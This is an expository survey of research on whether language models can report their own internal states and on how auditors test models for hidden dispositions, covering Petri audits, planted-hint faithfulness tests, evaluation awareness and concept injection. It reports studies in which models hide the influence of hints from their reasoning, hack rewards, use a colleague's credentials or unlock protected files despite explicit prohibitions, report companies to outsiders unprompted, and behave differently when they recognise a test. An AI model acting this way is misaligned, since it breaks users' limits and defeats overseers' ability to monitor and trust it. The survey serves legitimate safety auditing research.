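In new conversations, the researchers told the models to decide as a given agent but to report only how heavily they had weighted each attribute. They averaged ten reports per agent. The stated weights correlated moderately with the weights estimated from the models' choices, at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o mini. A correlation of 0.54 means that the two sets of weights share only about 29% of their variance.

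The models couldn't have produced this result from common sense, because a random agent is as likely to want a small condo as a large one. They also couldn't have inferred the weights from their earlier choices, which weren't in the conversation. When the researchers asked the models without the fine-tuning for the same reports, those models' stated weights correlated with the learned ones at only 0.10 and −0.01.

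Plunkett and colleagues then trained the models on correct reports for half of the agents and tested them on the other half. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75, close to the best result they cite for people, about 0.80. The training also improved reports on 100 new agents whose preferences the researchers had not trained into the models. The correlation for these agents rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o mini.

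A made-up example shows how the score works for one agent:

| Attribute | Weight from choices | Stated weight |
|---|---|---|
| Floor area | 100 | 90 |
| Ceiling height | −40 | −50 |
| Natural light | 60 | 40 |
| Quiet | 0 | 10 |
| Walkability | −80 | −70 |

The averages of the two columns are 8 and 4. To get the correlation, subtract each column's average from its entries, multiply the results in each row and add up the five products, which gives 18,840. Then divide by the square root of the product of the two columns' sums of squares:

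r = 18,840 / √(21,280 × 17,120) ≈ 0.99

The correlation would be the same if the model had reported weights half as large. This is reasonable, because halving all five weights wouldn't change any of an agent's choices.

### Two effects of one cause

A correlation of 0.99 shows that the model described its choices very well, but not that the preferences behind the choices caused the description. Suppose a second model learned a habit of choosing as Macbeth does and, separately, a description of Macbeth's tastes. It would make the same choices, state the same weights and also score 0.99. But if someone removed the habit and left the description, the model would choose differently and still state the same weights.

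This is causal bypassing. Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, credit the point to Adam Morris and Dillon Plunkett, who had both worked on the preference experiments. The two possibilities look like this:

grounded: training → preference → report

bypassed: preference ← training → report

In both cases, different training would have led to a different preference and a different report, so an experimenter who varies the training and sees the two change together can't tell which case applies. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that fine-tuning might have disposed the models to report the weights correctly without introspection. Their use of characters makes this easier to imagine, because a model could store "Macbeth likes large condos" the same way it stores facts about the play.

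The same problem affects the test in which GPT-4o predicted its changed answers, since the fine-tuning on Claude's answers could have altered the predictions directly. It also arises when a user suggests an answer in a prompt, and the model adopts it and then says that the suggestion influenced it. The suggestion may have caused the answer, but the model could also have read the suggestion in the conversation and assumed that it had an effect. An auditor can test this by finding suggestions that don't change the model's answers and checking whether the model still claims that they influenced it.

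*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* repeated the preference experiment on Qwen3, a family of open models, and found that a model can learn the behaviour long before it can describe it. Early in training, the choices of a model with 32 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) correlated with the intended weights at 0.82, but its reports correlated with its choices at only 0.25. Later in the same training, which never included reports, the figures were 0.92 and 0.83. Models with 4 and 8 billion parameters learned to choose well but ended with reports that correlated negatively with their choices, so learning the behaviour doesn't guarantee accurate reports. The larger model's reports may have improved because it began to draw on its preferences when reporting, or because it learned a separate description of them. The researchers then inspected the models' internal processes to find out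 which.

Tang and colleagues tested for bypassing directly, which also required access to the models' activations. They fine-tuned small models to report internal quantities, such as a single neuron's activation at a particular word. On ordinary text, the reports tracked the true values closely. They then replaced the neuron's value with a random one while the model was running. If the report depended on the neuron, it should have followed the new value.

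When researchers overwrote neurons' values, some reports on early layers followed the new values, with correlations as high as 0.86. For late layers, at all but the last position in the text, the reports did no better than chance. The models had learned to work out a neuron's usual value from other information that normally accompanies it. When the training included overwritten values, the reports followed them much better, and reports on unfamiliar text, such as Bengali, also improved. The experiment shows that a report can be highly accurate under normal conditions without depending on the thing it describes. It doesn't show how often this happens when a model describes itself in sentences, because these reports were numbers from a small added component.

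An auditor can still use a report that is not derived from the state it describes. If a model's stated weights match its choices across many agents, they help predict its choices in similar cases. But a company might later fine-tune the model on new choices that alter its preferences and leave a stored description of them unchanged. The report would then be wrong, and the auditor could not tell this from the earlier high score.

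### Comparing a model with its near-twins

The self-prediction experiments have a different weakness. GPT-4o and Llama may predict each other poorly simply because they differ in design and training data. A model almost identical to Llama might predict Llama as well as Llama predicts itself.

In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Siyuan Song and colleagues tested this idea on 21 open models, without fine-tuning them. They compared models in pairs. Some pairs differed only in the random numbers from which training started, some were the same model before and after it learned to follow instructions, and some were unrelated.

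The researchers measured each model's grammatical preferences in two ways. For the direct measure, they took a grammatical sentence and an ungrammatical one that differed from it in a single feature, and compared the probabilities that the model assigned to them:

direct preference = log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2)

For the prompted measure, the researchers asked the model questions such as which of two sentences was better English, and compared the probabilities of the two possible replies. If a model's answers draw on its own knowledge, its prompted preferences should match its own direct preferences better than they match those of a very similar model.

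The researchers found no such advantage. The models generally chose the correct sentence by either measure, but the correlation between the two measures never exceeded 0.25, even within the same model. One model's prompted preferences predicted another's direct preferences better when the two models were more alike. After accounting for this similarity, the researchers found that a model's prompted preferences predicted its own direct preferences no better than they predicted another model's. A second experiment, in which models chose between two possible next words, gave the same result on Wikipedia articles, news, grammatical nonsense and random strings of words.

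The study doesn't refute the self-prediction results, because Binder and colleagues found the advantage only after fine-tuning their models, which may create an ability that models otherwise lack. But their experiments didn't compare a model with a nearly identical one trained on its behaviour, which would be a much stronger comparison than GPT-4o was for Llama.

The negative result also doesn't show that the models' answers are ungrounded. If two models have almost the same internal state, an answer caused by the state of one will match the state of the other nearly as well. Comparing near-twins tests for privileged access, which means knowing something about one's own states that an outside observer with the same behavioural data doesn't know, and a report can be grounded without it.

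### Whether introspection requires privileged access

Researchers disagree about whether a causal link between an internal state and a report of it is enough for the report to count as introspection. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Iulia Comsa and Murray Shanahan argue that it is enough if the report is accurate, and they apply this standard to two reports from Google's Gemini models.

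In the first example, Gemini wrote a poem about elephants and said that its creative process included having "read the poem aloud several times", which it had no way of doing. Comsa and Shanahan don't count this description as introspection, because they think the model was most likely imitating how people talk about writing.

The second report was about the model's temperature setting, which affects how random its text is. At a low setting, Gemini noted that its recent replies had been consistent and focused, and correctly estimated that its temperature was low. Comsa and Shanahan count this as a minimal case of introspection because the temperature affected the text and the text led to the estimate. But the method wasn't dependable. At a high setting, the same question produced a garbled reply in which Gemini denied having a temperature setting of its own.

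Song and colleagues defend a stricter view in a second paper from 2025. As Singh and colleagues summarise it, a self-report counts as introspection only if it is more reliable than any method available to a third party using the same amount of computation or less. The temperature estimate seems to fail this test, because anyone could read Gemini's replies and draw the same conclusion.

The condition about resources keeps the stricter view from excluding every report. With full access to a model and unlimited time, an outsider could in principle work out any fact about its computation. But the model might report that fact using far fewer resources, which would make asking it worthwhile. An auditor has little reason to ask Gemini about its temperature if reading its replies works just as well, even though Gemini's estimate has the causal link that Comsa and Shanahan require.

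### Answers that the input gives away

Singh and colleagues made this kind of comparison for two earlier experiments, using simple classifiers as the third party. In the first, Ji-An and colleagues had a model read short descriptions of actions, such as telling a baby that you love or hate her, and computed a label for each from the model's activations. They showed the model some labelled descriptions and asked it to label new ones. It did well, which they took as evidence that it could introspect.

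Some of the labels came from a classifier that had learned to detect unethical actions from the activations. A model could therefore get these labels right by judging whether the action was unethical, without detecting anything about its activations. Singh and colleagues retrained the classifier on randomly shuffled ethical judgements. The new labels still came from the model's activations but were unrelated to ethics, and the model's accuracy fell almost to the level of always guessing the most common label.

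Other labels came from the direction in which the activations varied most. Classifiers that used only the words' initial representations, before any layer had processed them, matched or beat the model on these labels.

In the second experiment, Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues gave models false information, for example that the capital of France is Rome, and measured how strongly the true and false answers competed inside them. The models then had to predict which of three levels each answer's strength fell into. Singh and colleagues trained classifiers that saw only two names, such as "France" and "Rome":

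| Model and answer | Model's own accuracy | Classifier's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, true answer | 46% | 50% |
| Llama 3 70B, false answer | 54% | 55% |
| Gemma 3 27B, true answer | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma 3 27B, false answer | 42% | 50% |

The classifiers had no access to the rest of the prompt or to the models' later activations. Their success means that a model could pass these tests without access to its own states, though it doesn't prove that the models lacked such access. This criticism applies much less to the preference experiment, because nothing in the question reveals the random weights. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that its controls are strong but note that the reports may come from stored knowledge.

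They also argue that even privileged access isn't enough for introspection in a strong sense. A language model uses its activations for everything it does. Its judgement of whether a film review is positive depends on its internal states, but nobody would call this introspection. Introspection in the strong sense requires a second-order representation, which is a state that represents something about another of the system's states, such as that an answer was a guess.

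They describe a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a certain size, to show why accuracy can't settle whether a system has such a representation. The message could be reliable, and the alteration would cause it, but the rule only compares a number with a threshold. A system that truly monitored its own states could print the same message. Telling the two apart requires a test in which they would behave differently and, in the end, evidence about the system's internal workings. By this standard, simulating an answer and picking out its second letter isn't introspection either.

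A model may need very little self-knowledge to report an internal disturbance correctly. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) disturbed one of nine sentences inside a model. A simple classifier could identify the disturbed sentence far more often than chance, even before the model had received any training.

An auditor doesn't necessarily need a model to introspect in the strong sense. The threshold rule would be a useful alarm for anyone who knew how it worked, but someone who knew only its message might trust it too much, because it would go off for a large but harmless change and might miss a small but dangerous one.

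## Auditing for states the system does not report

When a risk-seeking model describes itself as risk-seeking, an auditor can check that claim. But a model can also have a disposition that it never reports, or that it denies, and the auditor then has to look for it in the model's behaviour.

Such an audit starts with a suspected disposition, described precisely enough to recognise in a transcript. The auditor writes scenarios in which a model with the disposition would probably show it and other models probably wouldn't, then changes one feature of a scenario at a time. Because a model's answers vary, the auditor runs each version many times. A person or another model grades the transcripts against written criteria. Finally, the auditor asks the model about the disposition and compares its answer with the results.

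*How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) shows how to vary a single feature. The researchers added a sentence to multiple-choice questions saying that a professor, a friend or a dog thought a particular answer was right. They kept everything else the same and ran each version of a question 200 or 500 times, depending on the model. If a model chooses the suggested answer much more often when it is attributed to the professor than to the dog, the named source must be the reason.

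Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) applies the same approach to a more complicated disposition. When models worked as agents inside fictional companies, some tried to report apparent wrongdoing to outsiders. The researchers then varied four features of the scenarios. Models reported more often when they were acting independently towards a goal that conflicted with the wrongdoing, and less often when the company's leaders weren't involved. Ominous remarks such as "The FDA cannot find out about this" had a measurable effect on only two models. In the last variation, models sometimes tried to report companies that had done nothing wrong, including one that dumped clean water into the ocean, even though the documents stated that this was safe. If a model explained its report as concern for public safety, this result would be a reason to doubt the explanation. Anthropic suspects that the models were partly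 playing a role in what looked like a story.

*Would this change your answer?* (2026) compared models' explanations with their behaviour, using 150 cases in which a hint had an effect and 150 in which it didn't for each kind of hint. Before the researchers trained them to explain their behaviour, the models almost never attributed an answer to a hint. Anthropic's Opus read the models' transcripts as an outside observer. When the hint was a user's opinion, Opus attributed every answer to it, including the half where it had no effect, so it did no better than chance. After training, the larger of two models explained its own answers about as well as Opus did from outside, so its success doesn't require privileged access to its internal states.

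### Automated auditors

Writing scenarios and reading transcripts by hand is slow, so researchers now have models do much of it. Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, uses seed instructions, which briefly describe a scenario and what to look for. In one scenario, the auditor model poses as a hospital administrator and asks the model under test, called the target, to review a patient's case. The files include a memo about administrators' plan to shut down systems that favour expensive treatments. The target can also disable the monitoring.

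In Petri, an auditor model turns the seed into a conversation. It writes the target's standing instructions, plays the user, and makes up tools and their results. It can also rewind the conversation to try a different approach. A judge model then scores the transcript from 1 to 10 on 36 dimensions, such as deceiving the user and self-preservation, and writes a summary that cites particular passages. People can investigate the scored transcripts, which may or may not reveal a lasting aim in the target.

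In the first release, Anthropic tested 14 models on 111 seeds, using five models as both auditors and judges. This produced 555 transcripts and 2,775 sets of scores for each tested model. The scores mean little in absolute terms because they depend on the choice of scenarios. They also depend on the judge, and GPT-5 rated several OpenAI models as less misaligned than other judges did. When the same judge scored transcripts twice, the two sets of scores typically correlated at 0.75 to 0.85.

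The auditor model's knowledge can affect the results even more. Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Audit tools of the trade*, used Petri to test for reward hacking, which they defined as using an unintended workaround on an impossible coding task. When the auditor could read transcripts of the target on a related benchmark, the average score rose for all four pairs of auditor and target, in one case from 1.7 to 6.1. The abstract of the benchmark's paper alone produced most of that increase. Giving the auditor a real codebase lowered the average in two pairs, in one case from 4.8 to 1.3. The targets were the same models throughout, so a low score may only mean that the auditor didn't know how to bring out the behaviour. The effect of the transcripts disappeared when the researchers framed reward hacking differently, and neither the transcripts nor the codebase had a consistent effect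 on the other two behaviours they tested.

Petri is nevertheless in regular use. Anthropic has included it in the alignment assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses it to test whether models would sabotage AI research. Anthropic has since handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, to keep it independent of any AI company.

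### Written reasoning and planted hints

Many models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. It often contains information that the answer leaves out, but it is still an output. The reasoning may be where the model works out its answer, or it may justify an answer that the model had already settled on. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (Dhoot, Hao and Roe, 2026) uses this distinction, which comes from earlier work by Emmons and colleagues.

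One way to tell these apart is to alter the reasoning so that it implies the opposite answer, give it back to the model and see whether the answer changes. Anthropic's researchers did this with true-or-false logic puzzles and found that the models' answers changed less often when the puzzles were easier. Reasoning about an easy question is therefore weaker evidence of how the model reached its answer.

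Planted-hint tests check whether the reasoning mentions an influence that the researchers know about. The best-known are in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by Chen and colleagues, whose method Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, describes and extends. The researchers first ask a multiple-choice question without a hint. They then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, they count it as influenced and check whether its reasoning acknowledges the hint:

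admission rate = influenced answers that acknowledge the hint / all influenced answers

The six kinds of hint included an expert's opinion, a claim that the model had chosen the answer before, and an answer key hidden in the question's metadata. When a hint influenced its answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. When further training led models to exploit hints more often for reward, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

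Young repeated the test on 12 open models, with 498 questions and 10,276 influenced answers. He graded the reasoning in two ways. In the first, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. In the second, a program searched for telltale words, and a panel of three models judged the cases it didn't catch. The results for six of the models were:

| Model | Admission rate, Claude Sonnet 4 | Admission rate, word search and panel |
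|---|---|---|
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7% | 37.1% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3% | 98.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8% | 94.8% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 81.0% | 71.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.9% | 94.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9% | 97.6% |

Over all 12 models, the rate was 69.7% by the first method and 82.6% by the second. For hints that cited a professor's opinion, the figures were 53.9% and 97.3%, probably because a word search counts any mention of the professor, even if the reasoning then gives another reason for the answer. The grading may also partly explain why DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% here and 39% in the earlier study. Young also used more explicit hints, and the model may have changed, so the higher figure isn't evidence that models are becoming more candid.

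In a rougher count based on keywords, models mentioned the hint in their reasoning in about 87.5% of influenced cases, but in their final answers in only 28.6%. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93.0% of its reasoning and in none of its answers. Young describes this as suppression, though a short answer to a multiple-choice question would leave out most of the reasoning in any case. Either way, an auditor who sees only the answers will miss most of the admissions.

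Dhoot and colleagues tested eleven models, several of them from 2026, on graduate-level science questions that each model could usually answer correctly. They measured how often each model followed a hint without mentioning it, then subtracted how often it chose the same option when given no hint. For simple hints in the metadata, the difference was positive for all eleven models, ranging from 0.03 for GPT-OSS-120B and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 to 0.38 for GPT-5.5.

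The researchers then planted hints that the model had to work out, such as (D × V + X) mod 4, where A is 0, B is 1 and so on. Here 3 × 21 + 23 = 86, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 4, so the hint points to option C. For most models, the rate of using these hints without mentioning them fell close to the baseline. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed them fairly often, but almost always disclosed that it had.

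Emmons and colleagues argued that a model can't hide a calculation it can only do by writing it down. This would be reassuring if the most dangerous tasks also required written reasoning. But Dhoot and colleagues found that models often wrote out the working even when they could have solved the hint without it, so necessity doesn't fully explain why they write it out. They warn that training a model against a monitor could remove this habit. Models may also have followed the harder hints less often because reasoning about a planted answer made them less inclined to use it.

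In most of these tests, the hint comes with the question, but an agent gets much of its information by searching emails or files. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, gave 15 open models evidence of a user's preferences, such as their politics, and counted an admission only if the reasoning stated a decision to tailor the answer. All 15 models admitted tailoring less often when the evidence came from a tool than when it came in the user's message. The difference ranged from 0.08 to 0.77 on a scale from 0 to 1. The models also admitted tailoring less often when they had to infer the preference from raw material than when a summary stated it. Telling them that someone would monitor their reasoning didn't reliably close the gap between tools and messages.

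An admission in the reasoning is much stronger evidence than silence. Suppose a model admits to a hint 25% of the time when the hint has influenced it, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet did, and never when it hasn't. An auditor who starts with a 50% probability that the hint had an effect, and finds no mention of it, should lower that probability only to 43%.

### What a clean record rules out

Suppose an auditor runs a model 300 times and sees no failures. If the model fails with probability p on each run, and the runs are independent, the probability of a clean record is:

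P(no failures in 300 runs) = (1 − p)^300

The chance of a record this clean is 5% if the true failure rate p is about 0.0099, and lower if p is any higher, so the 95% upper bound is about 1%. A model with a 1% failure rate would fail about 10,000 times in a million uses. For large numbers of runs, the bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of runs, so lowering it to one in a million would take about three million clean runs.

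Rates near this limit do occur. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) tested what coding agents do when their own login fails and a colleague's login details are in a nearby file. Three recent models used the colleague's details in 1% to 6% of audits. At a rate of 1%, 100 audits would have a 37% chance of missing the behaviour entirely.

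Runs are often not independent, which makes the upper bound too low. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) compared versions of a model using 1,500 Petri audits of each version, but the audits covered only 15 kinds of failure, and the scores clustered by kind. Suppose an auditor's 300 runs are 30 scenarios repeated ten times each. If the model always behaves the same way in a given scenario, the auditor has only 30 independent results, and the upper bound rises to almost 10%. It rises further if the grader misses some failures. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, cite a review of 445 articles on benchmarks, of which only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

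### When the model can recognise a test

The bound also assumes that the tests resemble ordinary use. Test scenarios can differ from ordinary use because their writers didn't anticipate what users would do, and running the same scenarios more times can't correct this. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) argues that current benchmarks largely neglect the interactions on which a deployed system's behaviour depends.

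Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can also make a model behave differently in an audit than in ordinary use. Capable models have schemed against their operators in experiments, so an auditor can't assume that a model behaves the same way when it suspects a test. Suppose a model recognises 240 of 300 runs as tests and always behaves well in those. Only the other 60 runs are evidence about ordinary use, and the upper bound rises from 1% to about 5%. If the model recognises all 300, the clean record gives no bound on its behaviour in ordinary use.

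*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026, with authors from AISI and Anthropic) cites earlier work in which some models voiced suspicion that they were being tested in 17% to 21% of audits. Models may also recognise a test without mentioning it. To measure how well models can tell audits from real use, Ahlqvist and colleagues showed each target model an audit transcript and a real one and asked which was more realistic. A model that couldn't tell them apart would choose the audit half the time.

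The researchers then tried to make the audits more realistic. Before each message, the auditor drafted several versions, revised them using criticism from a copy of the target, and sent the one that the copy judged most like real use. The table shows how often the target chose the audit as more realistic:

| Target | Standard Petri audit | After revision |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
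| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |

GPT-5.5 rarely voiced suspicion during audits, but it identified the standard audit 99% of the time when asked to compare. Its silence is therefore poor evidence that it mistakes the tests for real use. However, a model that can identify an audit when asked may not notice one while working on a task, so Ahlqvist and colleagues treat voiced suspicion as a lower bound on awareness and the comparison result as closer to an upper bound.

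The models also behaved differently in the more realistic audits. Concerning behaviour increased in Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Sonnet 4.6 had refused more obvious harmful requests in the standard audits, but more often went along with those buried in routine work. GPT-5.5 scored better, mainly because the new scenarios no longer provoked drastic acts such as emailing a regulator. The revisions also made the scenarios subtler and longer, so these changes don't show that the models had been behaving well for the test. Ahlqvist and colleagues think that current models rarely game such evaluations.

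Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) reports a similar difficulty. Its developers rewrote the seeds and added a classifier that sends implausible messages back to the auditor. Together, these changes reduced how often Claude models voiced awareness of being tested by a median of 47.3%. Rates of misaligned behaviour stayed about the same for most models, but several took less unprompted initiative. The developers read the transcripts and found that some models had missed the opportunity to misbehave, which now came later and among mundane details. A lower failure rate in a more realistic test can therefore mean that the model did not notice the opportunity.

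Auditors can also use a real software environment instead of inventing one. Dish, an extension to Petri that Meridian Labs developed with AISI, runs the target in the same software its users have, with the same standing instructions and tools. In coding scenarios, this raised the rate at which Sonnet 4.6 chose the audit as more realistic from 9% to 21%, but GPT-5.5's rate rose only from 0.1% to 3%.

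Lim and Neo cut records of real coding sessions partway through and had an auditor model continue them, playing the user and supplying the tool results. A judge model compared the continued sessions with other real sessions and chose the continued ones as more realistic 42% of the time. It chose the original sessions 43% of the time and audits built from scratch 29% of the time. In 900 continued sessions, the target models never said they were being tested and seemed unsure in only five, a rate no higher than in real sessions. But the realism comparison used only ten original sessions, each audit lasted at most three exchanges, and the researchers could count only the suspicions that the models put into words.

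### What behaviour can and can't settle

A single success can show that a model has a capability, as long as it didn't find the solution in its prompt or training text. If a model says it can't write a program that breaks into a server and then writes one that works, its statement was false. Failure is less informative, because the model may need better instructions or may be performing below its ability on purpose.

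Behaviour is also good evidence for a reliable pattern of choice. In one of Lim and Neo's scenarios, a coding agent needed to edit a read-only file. All three models sometimes got round the protection. When the project's instructions explicitly prohibited this, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro never did so, but Kimi K3 still did. If Kimi K3 claimed that it always respects such limits, these results would refute the claim, whatever process produced the behaviour. They also fit a warning from Moonshot, Kimi K3's developer, that the model can be excessively proactive.

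Showing that a system lacks an aim is much harder. Lindsey and colleagues' model, which had a concealed goal of pleasing its scoring software, would behave like any other model wherever the software's biases didn't matter. An auditor who didn't suspect this goal could run thousands of scenarios without including one where the goal made a difference. The sampling bound applies only to the kinds of situation the auditor samples, and an aim may affect behaviour only in other kinds.

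Good behaviour can also have several explanations. A model that leaves the read-only file alone may be respecting the user's limits, may not know how to get around them, or may suspect a test. An auditor can rule out ignorance by telling the model which command would unlock the file. To rule out suspicion, the auditor needs a scenario that the model believes is real, but the model may suspect a test without saying so. Researchers have therefore begun to look for this suspicion in the model's activations.

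## Planting a known state and asking the system to report it

When an auditor asks a model whether it suspects it is being tested, the auditor has no independent record of the right answer. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting a state in the model themselves. If they add the activation pattern for "bread" while the model reads an unrelated prompt, they know what they added and can mark the model's report as right or wrong. They can also run the same prompt without adding anything to measure how often the model reports a state that isn't there.

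Lindsey used this technique, called concept injection, to make Claude Opus 4.1 report a thought about shouting. Anthropic first published his experiments in October 2025, and most later work on the question builds on them.

### How injection works

The researcher first needs a pattern of activations that stands for a concept. Lindsey gave the model the prompt "Tell me about bread" and recorded its activations at one layer, at the last token before the reply. He did the same with many other words and subtracted their average:

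v(bread) = a(bread) − average of a(other words)

Here a is a list of activations and v is the concept vector. The subtraction removes what all the prompts have in common, such as the request for information, and leaves mostly what is particular to bread. Suppose a model has only three activations per token. If the prompt about bread gives (4, 1, 7) and the average for other words is (1, 1, 5), the vector for bread is (3, 0, 2).

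The researcher then multiplies the vector by a chosen strength, α, and adds it to the residual stream while the model processes a different prompt:

h′ = h + αv

If the activations at some token are (2, 5, 1) and the strength is 2, they become (8, 5, 5). Every later layer computes from the altered numbers, although the prompt hasn't changed.

Lindsey told the model in a prompt that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into it and would do so on half of the trials. He then asked whether it detected an injected thought and, if so, what the thought was about. He started the injection just before this question and continued it through the reply. At low strengths the model usually reported nothing, and at high strengths it strayed from the question or wrote garbled text. He therefore tried many layers and strengths, and his headline figures come from the settings that worked best.

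### Marking the reports

Lindsey requires an introspective report to meet four criteria: accuracy, grounding, internality and metacognitive representation. Injecting a concept makes accuracy easy to check, because the researcher chose the concept. It also tests grounding. The prompt is the same with and without the injection, so any systematic difference between the reports must come from the altered activations.

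Internality excludes reports that a model infers from text it has already written. A model injected with the "bread" vector might write about bread and then infer from its own words that something had happened. Lindsey therefore counted a trial as a success only if the model reported an injected thought before it mentioned the concept. In one failed trial, the model denied detecting anything, described its mental state as "my typical amphitheaters", and only then said it had noticed an injected thought about amphitheatres.

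Metacognitive representation is the hardest of the four to test. Suppose researchers stimulate a model so that it tends to say "love", then ask what it is thinking about. It might begin "I am thinking about" and finish with "love" only because that word has become more likely. The reply would be accurate and grounded, but the model would have registered nothing about its own state before it produced the word. Asking whether there is an injected thought makes it harder for the model to answer correctly in this way, because a tendency to say "love" doesn't by itself lead to the answer "yes". Lindsey regards this as indirect evidence and says he hasn't directly demonstrated metacognitive representation.

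Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and layer, which was about two-thirds of the way through the model. The standard Claude models produced no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. By the previous section's calculation for clean records, the actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3%. Even at that rate, a correct report from Opus 4.1 would be at least six times as likely with an injection as without one.

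The lack of a report is much weaker evidence, because Opus 4.1 failed to report most injections correctly. Some denials were plainly wrong. For example, after Lindsey injected "ocean", the model wrote that it detected nothing and that "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

A model might also claim to detect a thought because this lets it mention the planted word. Lindsey tested this by also telling the model to talk about a concept of its choice if it detected nothing. Opus 4.1 could then mention the planted word without claiming to detect it, but it still succeeded in 18% of 50 trials.

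The explanation in the prompt mattered much more. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", injection raised the rate of yes answers from 20% to 42%, but just 2 of 50 replies suggested awareness of the concept. An auditor who doesn't already suspect an injection would therefore learn little from such a general question.

### Whether the model meant to say something

Lindsey also tested how models answer a question that comes up in ordinary conversation, whether they meant what they said. He showed a model a sentence and asked for the first word that came to mind. He then put a random word, such as "bread", into its reply and asked whether it had meant to say that. Models usually answered, correctly, that it was an accident.

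A model could know this either from rereading the conversation or from what it had computed before the word appeared. To find out which, Lindsey injected the vector for "bread" at the earlier sentence, so that the activations there resembled those of a model about to talk about bread. The conversation stayed the same, but Opus 4.1 disowned the word less often. It sometimes made up a reason why the sentence had brought bread to mind.

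To control for the effect of any disturbance, Lindsey also injected an unrelated concept in the same place, and the reduction occurred only with the matching word. Injecting "bread" after the forced word didn't work either. The model's answer therefore depends partly on its activations from before the word, which satisfies grounding. But the new answer was false, because Lindsey had written the word. Someone who can alter a model's activations can make it take responsibility for words it didn't choose, and its explanation may sound reasonable.

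The effect was strongest slightly over halfway through the model and absent at the layer that worked best for reporting injected thoughts. Lindsey infers that models probably use several narrow mechanisms rather than one general ability to observe themselves. Success on one kind of self-report is therefore weak evidence that a model will succeed on another.

### Detecting a change without knowing its content

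Lindsey's success rate combines two achievements, detecting that something has changed and naming the concept. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, measured them separately in two large open models, using 821 concepts. Their detection rates leave out incoherent replies. The table gives each model's highest rates at any layer, averaged over several strengths:

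| | Qwen3-235B | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Detected an injection | 53.9% | 31.7% |
| Named the right concept | 13.9% | 12.9% |
| False alarms in clean runs | 0 of 30 | 0 of 50 |
| Share of wrong names that were "apple" | 74.8% | 21.3% |

There were too few clean runs to show that false alarms are very rare. The true rate could be almost 10% for Qwen and 6% for Llama, though both figures are still far below the detection rates.

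The models' wrong answers suggest that they often detect an injection without having access to its content. A model with partial access should make near misses, such as "cake" for "bread". But Qwen answered "apple" in 3,542 of the 4,733 cases where it named the wrong concept. When Lederman and Mahowald excluded the "apple" answers, Qwen's other wrong guesses were also more concrete and pleasant than the injected concepts. The models seem to default to common, pleasant words for everyday things.

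The models can name some injected concepts correctly without observing anything about themselves. Adding the vector for bread makes the word "bread" more likely in the text the model writes next. When the model completes its sentence after answering "yes", this increase may be enough to produce the right word. In another experiment, the researchers stopped the injection just before Qwen began its reply. Qwen then mentioned the concept much less often, and they concluded that it detects whether there is an injection before it identifies the concept.

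The researchers also replaced the model's acknowledgement of the instructions, normally "Ok", with the concept word. This raised Qwen's naming rate by up to 17.7 percentage points and its detection rate by up to 11.4. Llama's naming rate rose by up to 9.3 points and its detection rate by up to 7.8. These results are less persuasive because a model with the word "bread" already in its context has an obvious candidate to name, and because detection improved too.

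Lederman and Mahowald compare their findings with Nisbett and Wilson's account of people who explain their choices by plausible guesswork. The comparison fits well when the model names the wrong concept, but it is less certain when the model names the right one, because a model that usually guesses could still have some access to the content when it succeeds. A checker should assess the claim to have detected a thought separately from the claim about its content. When Qwen says that it detects an injected thought about apples, the report may be good evidence that a thought was injected, even though the detail about apples is probably made up.

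### The parts of the model that produce the report

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Macar, Yang and colleagues, including Lindsey, looked for the computation behind these reports. They worked mainly with Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, and injected 500 concepts.

They traced detection to a two-stage process. Soon after the layer of the injection, features they call evidence carriers respond to the disturbance, with different concepts activating different carriers. Later in the model, a common set of gate features promotes the answer "No", and the evidence carriers suppress these gate features. The model therefore answers "No" by default, and reports an injection when the carriers suppress the gate features enough. It names the concept using largely separate mechanisms in later layers, which agrees with what Lederman and Mahowald inferred from behaviour.

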